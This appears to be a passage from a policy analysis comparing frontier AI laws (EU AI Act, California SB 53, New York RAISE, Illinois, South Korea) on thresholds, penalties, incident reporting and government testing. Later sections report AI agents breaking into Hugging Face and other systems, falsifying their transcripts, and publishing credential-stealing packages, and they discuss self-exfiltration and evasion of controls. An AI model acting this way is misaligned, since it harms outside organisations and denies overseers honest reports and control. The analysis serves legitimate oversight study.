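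Developers would shop for the most lenient private regulator if they could. Hadfield replies that a regulator that failed to meet the outcomes set by the government would lose its licence and all its customers. This threat works best when failures are frequent enough to measure. A government can compare accident rates for self-driving cars, but five years without a biological attack would be little evidence that a private regulator's tests were good. For rare disasters, officials would have to examine the tests directly, which would take much of the expertise they had hoped private regulators would supply.

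*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which a developer could have an authorised private body certify that it meets a heightened standard of care. In return, the law would protect the developer from tort claims (civil claims for damages) over its customers' misuse of its models. The certificate would cover the whole company, including models it used only internally. Ball argues that a centralised government regulator would adapt too slowly, and that frontier developers are easier to supervise without a sudden expansion of the state because there are few of them.

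Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher, objects in The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet* that private governance would "further atrophy state capacity", because governments would have less reason to keep up with the technology and lawmakers might grow complacent. He was writing about SB 813, a California bill that, as introduced, similarly offered protection from liability in exchange for certification. Leicht compares the private bodies to the credit rating agencies that approved risky loans before the 2008 financial crisis. He also points out that these bodies could not stop a reckless release, because only a government has that power.

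Leicht accepts private governance if the state builds its own expertise at the same time, which seems right. Hadfield agrees that her scheme depends entirely on the government's ability to regulate the private regulators. Ball's scheme has the additional weakness that a reckless developer could stay out of it, so a state could not rely on it alone to prevent the worst harm.

Delegating supervision to a private regulator would not relieve the state of its duty. In Costello-Roberts v. United Kingdom (1993), a case about corporal punishment at a private school, the European Court of Human Rights said that a state cannot absolve itself of responsibility by delegating its obligations to private bodies. If a private regulator exercised governmental authority under its licence, its conduct might also count as the state's own under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility.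 The state could then be responsible for the regulator's mistakes as well as its own.

### If rivals would race ahead

A home state may object that strict rules would only let a rival country take the lead. The United States makes this argument about China, and some people in China presumably make it about the United States.

Competition with other states has little support in law as an excuse for doing nothing. In the Srebrenica judgment, the International Court of Justice rejected the claim that one state's efforts would have been useless because others also had to act. The Dutch Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in Urgenda (2019), holding that the Netherlands had to cut its greenhouse gas emissions even though they were a small share of the world's. International law can excuse a breach on grounds of necessity, but only if the breach is the sole way to protect an essential interest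 from grave and imminent danger. A general fear of falling behind is neither specific nor imminent enough. It would also be a poor answer to Kenya or Brazil, which could be harmed by a US model without taking part in the rivalry.

The argument is more convincing against particular measures. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* cites reports that the June restrictions encouraged AI development elsewhere, particularly in Asia. Chinese models could reportedly do most of what Fable 5 could, so foreign customers had an alternative that US export controls could not reach. Cutting off access may therefore reduce a home state's influence without keeping the capability from anyone. A government can reasonably consider these effects when deciding what precautions to take.

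Testing is much less likely to have this effect. Vetting under the June executive order would take up to a month, and a developer can continue its research while officials test a finished model. Anthropic lost the use of its newest models for 18 days in June and still released their successors in November. One interruption cannot show the effect of permanent rules, but it casts doubt on the claim that any delay would be decisive. A government that makes this claim should estimate how long a particular rule would delay its developers and compare that with their lead.

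The rival may also be willing to adopt similar rules. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* identifies testing before deployment as the strongest point of agreement between the two countries. It reports that Chinese standards and a bipartisan US draft bill use comparable thresholds for training computation, and suggests a possible international threshold of 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, combined with capability tests. This overlap weakens the assumption that one side would have to accept such a rule alone, though a written agreement would not prove that either country tested its models honestly.

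Some precautions would help a country in a race. If a developer fails to protect its model weights and a rival steals them, the rival gets the benefit of the training without paying for it. A government worried about losing its lead has a particularly good reason to require better security.

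## Scaling developers' obligations to what they can do

A state that regulates frontier AI has to decide how much to demand of each company. Google can meet a new testing requirement by hiring another team, but the same requirement might put a start-up out of business. The start-up might also build something dangerous. Most legislatures set numerical thresholds, usually for training computation or revenue, and place heavier duties on the developers above them.

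### Capacity, size and danger

A developer's capacity includes control over its models, such as the ability to change them, monitor their use and withdraw them. It also includes specialists who can test the models for dangerous abilities, computers to run the tests on, and money to fix any problems found.

Larger developers often have more capacity and pose more danger, but not always. A supermarket chain that trained a large model would have plenty of revenue but might have nobody who could test the model for biological risks. A laboratory with 40 specialists might test it very well. A developer that publishes its model's weights has little control over the model afterwards, however rich it is.

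The danger a model poses is a reason to require a precaution, and the developer's capacity helps determine who should take it and how. Low capacity can justify shorter reports or government help with testing, but it is a poor reason to release a model that might help someone grow a dangerous virus. A developer that cannot afford to test for that risk can hold the model back, just as a country that cannot supervise a frontier laboratory can decline to host one.

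Legislatures usually use training computation as a stand-in for danger and revenue as a stand-in for capacity, rather than measuring either directly. *California SB 53* (2025), a statute on frontier models, makes this explicit by requiring officials to recommend each year whether to update its definitions so that its top tier covers "well-resourced frontier developers".

### What each trigger measures badly

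Developers can estimate training computation before anybody has tested a model, and often before training starts. For common designs, the total is roughly six floating-point operations (FLOP) times the number of parameters (the model's weights) times the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under California's threshold of 10^26.

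If another model with a trillion parameters wrote 10 trillion of those tokens, producing them took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, at about two operations per parameter per token. If the law counts that work, the total for the model trained on them is 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which exceeds the threshold. The European Commission's guidelines count it. California's statute mentions the original training run and later modifications, but not the production of training data. South Korea's guidelines accept theoretical estimates, statistical methods and hardware logs, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*.

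Even an accurate total of training computation may be a poor guide to danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of OpenAI's o1, which became better at mathematics and coding largely by spending more computation on each answer. The much smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in those fields, though it almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP in training. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) urged South Korea to drop the computation test and have its AI safety institute evaluate models in use. Computation can still help a regulator with few experts decide which models to examine first.

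Revenue is easy to verify, but it measures how much a developer sells rather than its technical means. Safe Superintelligence, which an OpenAI co-founder started, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. Revenue also lags behind growth. California uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a developer whose sales rose from $90 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 would remain in the lower tier until January 2028.

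Tested capability is a more direct measure of danger. But testing requires a model, so it usually happens after much of the training is done, and the results depend on how hard the testers try. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one would bring them heavier duties.

A regulator could instead designate particular models or companies. This is the most flexible method and could cover an unusual model that no numerical test would. But officials have to know about the model first, and developers can't be sure in advance whether they will be covered. Designation works best in a state with the expertise to use it.

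### The European Union

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its test results and number of users.

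All developers of general-purpose models must prepare technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some relief for open models. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk:

- evaluating the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assessing and reducing systemic risks at the EU level;
- recording and reporting serious incidents;
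- protecting the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

These duties have no revenue threshold. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that developers can follow to show compliance, allows simpler methods for small and medium-sized companies and for "small mid-caps", which are slightly larger. These companies may also be exempt from some reporting and can ask the EU's AI Office for support with outside evaluations. The Code simplifies the process for them because their capacity is limited, but they still have to assess and reduce the risks of their models.

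### California, New York and Illinois

The three US states with frontier AI statutes set a higher computation threshold and then divide developers by revenue. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 FLOP. It is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates (companies under common control with it) together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

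In California, a frontier developer of any size must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses and restrictions on them. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and it must report critical safety incidents. A large frontier developer must do considerably more. It has to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe:

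- how the developer decides that a model's capabilities could be catastrophic;
- what it does to reduce the risk;
- how it uses outside evaluators;
- how it protects unreleased weights;
- how it manages models that it uses only internally.

The developer must review the framework every year and publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a model. Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) that the EU's similar duties involve disclosing directly to regulators.

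SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade human control. A million small, separate frauds would therefore not count, however much they cost in total. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage either.

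Under California's statute, the developer chooses its own capability thresholds and does not have to stop at any particular level of risk. The state can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, but a developer can reduce the chance of a penalty by making few firm promises.

New York's legislature first passed a bill covering models that needed more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Lawmakers agreed to replace the cost test with California's $500 million revenue test, as National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains. Governor Kathy Hochul had complained that the original lacked "adequate specificity", and she signed the amendments in March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements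 for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It copies most of California's duties but goes slightly further by requiring the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules and add reporting requirements. Large developers share the office's costs through the kind of fee that pays for US nuclear inspectors. The act exempts academic research at accredited universities in New York.

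Illinois enacted its law in July 2026 and went further. It is the only one of the three to require an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large frontier developer must hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as large, if that is later. The process works as follows:

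1. The developer chooses an auditor with expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result.
2. The auditor sees all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require it to work on the premises and limit note-taking.
3. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls.
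4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted report to two state authorities.

The audit covers compliance with the statute's requirements, including the developer's own framework, but does not certify that a model is safe. A developer could pass by fully following a weak framework. The audit would still make it harder for a developer to publish an impressive framework and then ignore it, and the list of deviations would help the state government learn where developers have trouble.

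### South Korea, China and the US Congress

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) reports that a government notice about the act's implementing decree set the threshold for "high-performance" AI at 10^26 FLOP. Article 32 requires developers of such systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and to maintain a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The act has no equivalent of the $500 million tier.

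A separate set of duties covers "high-impact" AI, used in sensitive fields such as energy or finance. A system can fall into both categories, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* contrasts South Korea's technical threshold with Europe's focus on uses. Much of the EU's law does focus on uses, but it also includes a computation threshold, set at a tenth of South Korea's.

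Asia Business Daily reported that no model in the world met the Korean standard in September 2025. That claim is doubtful if computation is the test, because Epoch AI had estimated that xAI's Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Outsiders can find it hard to verify who is covered when developers do not publish their computation totals.

China's main binding rules for generative AI, issued in 2023, apply to companies that offer a service to the public. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people also require a security assessment and registration. The rules exclude research that stays inside a company, so they might not cover a powerful model without public users. They set no threshold for training computation.

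US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that sets a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP and does not vary obligations by revenue. The bill, which Congress has not passed, would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment or pay at least $1 million a day.

### Four developers

Four hypothetical developers, each offering its models in every place in the table, show how much the choice of trigger matters.

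- Gantry has revenue of $40 billion and has trained a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP.
- Harrow used 2 × 10^26 FLOP but has revenue of only $90 million.
- Linden has revenue of $700 million and used 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Thanks to better training methods, its model is nearly as capable as Harrow's.
- Wren is a team of four people with no revenue. They downloaded an open model that somebody else had trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, removed its safeguards and trained it further on virology, using 10^22 FLOP of their own. It now gives useful help with dangerous viruses.

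| | EU | California | New York, from 2027 | Illinois | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gantry | Systemic-risk duties | Upper tier | Upper tier | Upper tier, with audits from 2028 | Covered |
| Harrow | Systemic-risk duties, perhaps with simpler methods | Lower tier | Lower tier | Lower tier | Covered |
| Linden | Systemic-risk duties | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
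| Wren | Probably not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Probably not covered | Unclear |

Linden earns more than $500 million but falls outside all three US state laws, because revenue matters only if a company first meets the computation test. Harrow's model could be as dangerous as Gantry's, but none of these laws would require Harrow to publish a safety framework. In the EU, Harrow would have to assess and reduce its model's risks.

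These laws produce their worst result with Wren, which has the most dangerous model and almost no duties. California and New York count someone as a frontier developer only if they used, or intend to use, enough computation to pass the threshold. Illinois's definition is slightly looser, and its attorney general could argue that the original training counts. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model usually becomes responsible for the new version only after using more than a third of the original computation. For Wren that would be almost 7 × 10^25 FLOP, over 6,000 times what it used. South Korea's threshold applies to a system's cumulative computation, so Wren's duties there depend on whether the original developer's computation counts.

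Other laws still apply. Wren's members could face prosecution if they knowingly helped someone make a weapon, and victims might sue them. But those remedies mostly come after the harm, and a team of four could not pay for the damage an epidemic would cause.

### What a violation can cost

The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Gantry's maximum fine would be 1.2 billion (treating a euro as equal to a dollar), or about 11 days of revenue. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, or about 13 minutes of Gantry's revenue.

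New York's maximum penalty is also $1 million for a first violation, but it rises to $3 million for each later one. Illinois uses the same scale, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. South Korea can fine a company up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000, for failing to give certain notices, failing to appoint a domestic representative or disobeying an order to stop or correct a violation, according to IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*.

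| Maximum penalty | Gantry (40 billion) | Harrow (90 million) |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 1.2 billion, or 3% of turnover | 15 million, or about 17% of turnover |
| California | 1 million per violation | None under SB 53's penalty section |
| New York and Illinois | 1 million, then 3 million per violation | None under the main penalty sections |
| South Korea | About 20,000 | About 20,000 |

Gantry would have to commit 1,200 violations in California to face the same maximum penalty as in the EU. The statute does not specify how to count violations, so it is uncertain how many Gantry could commit. A failure to publish one document might be one violation, or the attorney general might argue that it is several.

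The EU sets only a maximum fine, and the Commission has to keep the actual amount proportionate, so Harrow would probably pay much less than 17% of its turnover. In the three US states, Harrow has duties as a frontier developer, but the main civil penalties apply only to large developers. If Harrow published nothing, it would break the law but face no fine under those sections.

A low penalty can still work if the company fears publicity or the loss of government contracts. But California's maximum fine would cost Gantry less than delaying a profitable model by an hour. Unlike a fixed sum, a percentage cap adjusts automatically to the developer's means.

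### Regulating companies or models

Ball and Ramakrishnan want laws to cover large developers as companies, rather than depend mainly on the features of particular models. They think frontier AI is more like banking than drug making. A regulator can approve a medicine as a product because it changes little after it leaves the factory, but regulators supervise a bank as a whole because its products can become risky overnight if its internal controls fail.

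Rules that apply only to individual large models would miss many of the risks from frontier AI, because those risks do not come from a single model's features. An employee might sabotage the systems that monitor a developer's models, or a foreign government might steal a powerful training method. A developer might also run hundreds of small models together, each below the regulatory threshold.

Company-wide rules would also avoid some arguments about definitions. Developers constantly adjust and combine their models, so it is often unclear when a model is new enough to require another report. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a covered company could instead report at regular intervals on new abilities and dangers across all its models, and report major decisions in between.

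They propose, for example, a trigger of more than $1 billion a year in spending on research and development of general-purpose AI. This would cover a rich laboratory without customers, which a revenue test would miss. They expect the group of leading companies to change more slowly than the models do, so legislators would have to revise this trigger less often than one based on models. They also hope it would spare small companies and let regulators concentrate on a handful of firms.

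The US state laws already go some way towards this. They use computation to define a frontier developer, but a large developer's duties cover its security, internal governance and internal use of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe such a combination as a possible intermediate step. Their argument about what the rules should contain is persuasive, as the break-in at Hugging Face during OpenAI's internal testing illustrates, but their argument about the trigger is less persuasive. Of the four invented developers, only Gantry would clearly meet it. Harrow would not be covered if it spent $400 million a year, even though its model exceeded every computation threshold in the table.

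A legislature could reduce this gap by covering any developer that spends $1 billion a year or trains a model above a set amount of computation, and by letting a regulator designate others that have dangerous models. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention combined triggers of this kind but do not settle on one.

### Incumbents and avoidance

It is reasonable to suspect that regulation protects the largest companies when every developer has the same paperwork. If frameworks, reports and an audit cost $5 million a year, Gantry would spend about 0.01% of its revenue on them, while Harrow would spend more than 5%. A $500 million revenue threshold largely answers this objection, because a company just above it would spend 1% of its revenue and Harrow would be exempt from most of the work.

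Established companies still keep some advantage. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers had already written safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law mostly requires them to continue. A newcomer has to build the same system while growing fast. The EU's rules are more open to this criticism than the US state laws because they have no revenue threshold, though the Code's simpler methods help.

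Companies may also try to avoid thresholds by dividing their spending among several legal entities, stopping training just below 10^26 FLOP, or training a small model on a large one's answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long experience with companies that split themselves up to escape rules, and that so few firms work at the frontier that such tricks would be obvious. SB 53 already adds affiliates' revenue together, which works well for subsidiaries but does not cover a rich investor that supports a developer without controlling it.

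Regulators have a harder time stopping developers who avoid a computation threshold by changing their training methods. A developer that gets the same abilities from less computation may be evading the law or may just be good at engineering, and a regulator usually cannot tell which from the total computation used. The threshold therefore needs regular revision. California's technology department must recommend updates annually from 2027, but only the legislature can change the definitions.

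### Small developers with dangerous models

The main objection to regulating only large companies is that small ones may also build dangerous systems. California's legislature recognised this in SB 53, finding that smaller companies or models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation may then be needed. Ball and Ramakrishnan agree that their approach might be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread widely. They admit they have no very good answer beyond making critical infrastructure more resilient, and they warn that strict controls on possessing powerful models could threaten personal liberty.

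One partial answer is a lower threshold for particularly dangerous subjects. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, generally required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. This could cover a specialised biology model from a small company. It would not have covered Wren, which used even less computation and started from a general model.

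A state could also put the duty on the developer that published the open model. Before publication, that developer controlled the weights and probably had more expertise than Wren. It could foresee that somebody would try to remove the safeguards. A law could require it to try removing them itself and withhold the weights if the result was too dangerous. OpenAI ran such a test in 2025 before publishing its gpt-oss models, training a version to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. This duty is useful only if it applies before release, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

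## Laws that make developers inform the state

A developer usually learns of a danger before any government does, because it runs the first tests on a new model and reads the logs when something goes wrong. Suppose a developer finds in March that an unreleased model can guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus, and the government first reads about it in a newspaper in September. During those six months, the government has only general warnings and no access to the model, so a duty scaled to its knowledge requires little of it. A law requiring the developer to report the finding promptly would close most of this gap in knowledge.

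Such laws are recent. As of July 2025, only China and the European Union required incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California followed that September, and New York's rules start in January 2027.

### From the first notice to the first test

The table lists the sources of information roughly in the order a regulator encounters them. "Code" means the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which sets deadlines where the AI Act has none.

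| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a large model | Art. 52: to the Commission, within two weeks | None | None for individual models |
| Safety framework | Code: to the AI Office, within five business days of completion | § 22757.12(a)–(b): on the developer's website; material changes within 30 days | As in California |
| Confidential risk summary | Art. 55 and Code: model report to the AI Office, normally by release | § 22757.12(d): risks from internal use, to the Office of Emergency Services, every three months | Risks from internal use, to the new office in the Department of Financial Services, every three months |
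| Incident report | Art. 55(1)(c): to the AI Office, "without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | § 22757.13: to the Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days; to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | To the new office, within 72 hours |
| Whistleblowing | Art. 87: to the AI Office or national authorities | Labor Code § 1107.1: to the attorney general or a federal authority | No section of its own |
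| Documents on request | Art. 91: to the Commission, by the date it sets | No special power | No special power |
| Testing by the state | Art. 92: access for the Commission or its experts, by the date it sets | None | None |

The EU's two-week period can begin before training ends, because a developer that has booked the computers knows roughly how much computation it will use. The Commission then has time to prepare questions, though the notice does not describe what the model can do. If a developer fails to notify the Commission, the EU's scientific panel of independent experts can send it a "qualified alert" about the model under Article 90. In California, officials may first hear of a model when its developer publishes the release documents.

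A published framework lets journalists, rivals and employees compare a developer's promises with its conduct. California allows redactions to protect trade secrets and security, but the developer must keep the full text for five years. Under the EU's Code, the AI Office gets an unredacted copy, while the public may get only a summary. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) listed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. Meta had not signed, so the Commission has to regulate it through the Act itself and document requests.

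The quarterly summaries in California and New York cover a period when officials would otherwise hear very little, while a company uses a powerful model it has not released. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, describes a serious weakness in these summaries in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* and the recommendations published with it. California's developers have to summarize only the assessments they chose to make, so a company that examines its internal risks less closely has less to report. The EU's model report usually arrives when the model is released, and may never arrive if the model stays inside the company.

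Employees may know what a developer's report leaves out. SB 53 protects those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. Other employees have to rely on general labour law, as do all employees in New York. The EU applies its general whistleblower directive, and AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the Commission had opened a confidential online tool. Engineers in San Francisco can use the tool, but the directive would probably not protect them from being fired there.

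Article 91 allows the Commission to request the documents a developer must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*. The scientific panel can also prompt such a request. On-site inspections have a different legal basis. The AI Office can inspect premises and interview people about AI systems within its exclusive competence, including products built by the same company as the underlying model, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It could therefore inspect a developer's premises because of a chatbot, although the inspection power does not cover the model as such.

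California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power. LawAI points out that an incident report under SB 53 can also be very brief. The developer has to give the date of the event, summarise it, explain why the law covers it, and say whether the company was using the model internally. The statute doesn't let the office demand a follow-up report or a technical investigation, although the attorney general has general investigative powers.

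### What counts as a serious incident

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents". The Act defines these as incidents that directly or indirectly lead to one of four kinds of harm:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
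- serious harm to property or the environment.

Legislators wrote this definition for AI systems, meaning finished products with a particular use, such as software that ranks job applicants. They added the rules on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and did not adapt the definition.

LawAI applied the Act to the break-in at Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt, Hugging Face does not count as critical infrastructure under EU law, and there was no public sign of a sufficiently serious violation of fundamental rights. The remaining category, harm to property, seems to cover only physical objects. Read literally, the Act did not require OpenAI to report that about 700 of its agents had attacked another company.

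The Commission's guidelines add "serious cybersecurity breaches" related to a model, and give cyberattacks and "(self-)exfiltration" as examples. In self-exfiltration, a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment. LawAI infers that a model can be the attacker as well as the target. It also argues that the wider reading fits the purpose of reporting, because a regulator cannot supervise systemic risks it does not know about.

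This is persuasive as a guide to what developers should do, but less certain to support a fine. Neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court, and a company could object that the Commission was punishing it for not reporting something the Act's definition leaves out. OpenAI would have a weaker case than most because it signed the Code, which expressly requires reports of serious cybersecurity breaches.

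California's definition excludes different events. Of its four kinds of "critical safety incident", three require physical harm or a realised catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. New York's definition follows California's closely.

| Event | EU, literal definition | EU, Commission's reading | California |
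|---|---|---|---|
| An agent escapes a test and copies a company's files | No | Yes, if the breach is serious | Probably not |
| A thief copies the weights of a model on sale | No | Yes | Only if someone is hurt |
| A chatbot's bad advice leads to one patient's death | Yes | Yes | No |
| A model hides its actions from its developer; nobody is hurt | No | Unclear | Only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |

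Some of OpenAI's agents falsified their transcripts during the Hugging Face incident, so California officials might argue that the fourth category applied. OpenAI could reply that the deception did not increase the risk of a catastrophe. A reporting duty that depends on such an argument is a poor way for the state to learn about an attack quickly.

It is also unclear whether the AI Act applied to the incident, because the Act mainly covers models on the EU market and OpenAI did not intend to release the model chiefly responsible for the break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, went on sale on 9 July 2026, after the incident had started but before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. LawAI thinks that Sol's involvement was probably enough to bring the incident within the Act, and that a proper report then had to cover the internal model as well. If the internal model had acted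 alone, OpenAI would have had a better argument that it did not have to report the incident.

Developers' record of reporting incidents in 2026 is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their agents' intrusions before the public heard of them, according to officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But LawAI found that OpenAI did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of Ruby software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI also has not said whether it reported the June breach of an Australian government health portal. Legal uncertainty may explain part of this, and a clearer definition would at least remove that excuse.

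California may be the first to change its law. Executive Order N-9-26 directed state officials to recommend a definition that covers loss-of-control incidents like the one at Hugging Face. LawAI wants the statute to list observable events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack, and to require a report whether or not harm follows. LawAI also wants the duty to apply to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models. SB 53 now covers only incidents involving models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and public data does not show whether the internal model in the Hugging Face case exceeded that threshold.

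### Testing by permission and testing by order

A report contains what the developer noticed and chose to write down, so a government that tests the model itself may find things the report leaves out. Until August 2026, European governments could test models only with the developer's consent, and access varied by company. In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no such offer, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

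The United Kingdom had done better. Its AI Security Institute tested an early Mythos model in April, and the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. In September, however, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first, although comparable US organisations had received access. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeated the claim without verifying it.

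First-hand sources do not settle whether this happened. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model names the US research group METR as an outside tester but does not mention the UK institute. That fits the newspaper's report but does not prove it. The Cabinet Office did not deny the report, but said that the institute worked closely with companies "including Anthropic" and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. The claim therefore rests on the *Financial Times*'s sources, whom Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, describes only as familiar with the matter.

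Under a voluntary system like the British one, developers may share unfinished models and explain problems informally, which they might not do with an agency that can fine them. But the government loses access to a model when its developer stops cooperating, and that may happen with the model the government most needs to examine.

The European Commission can now order access under Article 92, either to assess compliance when documents are insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. The *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, makes this power unusually broad. An order can cover a model's source code, its weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, and can give testers at least the access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the testers are doing, since a developer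 that could see the test questions might prepare the model for the next round of tests.

None of the three laws requires a state test before release, so a model may be on sale before the Commission examines it. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, but still had no access to Mythos 5.1, according to TNW. The Commission already had its new power by then, but that power produces information only when the Commission uses it. US export controls were another obstacle in the summer. If the US forbade a transfer that the Commission had ordered, the developer could not comply with both.

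### The Commission's first requests

The Commission first sent letters requesting information under Article 91 in late August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday, so the earlier date is more likely.

One set of letters asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models in use. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that a developer of a general-purpose model can be fined for ignoring such a request or giving a misleading answer, so the letters were binding in practice. A company may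 decline a simple request about some other AI systems.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had broken into outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed, without verifying it, the report that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office had found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not name the recipients, but said the questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

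Developers may dispute whether the Commission can ask about tests, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, complained that this leaves Europeans "unprotected". Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier answered that the law applies from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market, as The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reported. No court has ruled on the question. The Commission has a reasonable argument when the developer already sells other models in the EU, because how it contains agents during tests is evidence of how well it manages those models' risks. The argument is weaker for a company with nothing on the EU market.

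### Secrets, leaks and confessions

Developers object that reports will give away their methods. A description of how a company trains a model to avoid detection by its own monitors could be worth a great deal to a rival. Both EU and California law keep reports largely confidential, and in EU penalty proceedings the Commission can restrict sensitive files to named outside lawyers and experts. This protects trade secrets reasonably well, but other developers with the same fault may not learn about it. LawAI notes that California's officials may share an incident report with the federal government but not with those developers, and it recommends alerting them confidentially.

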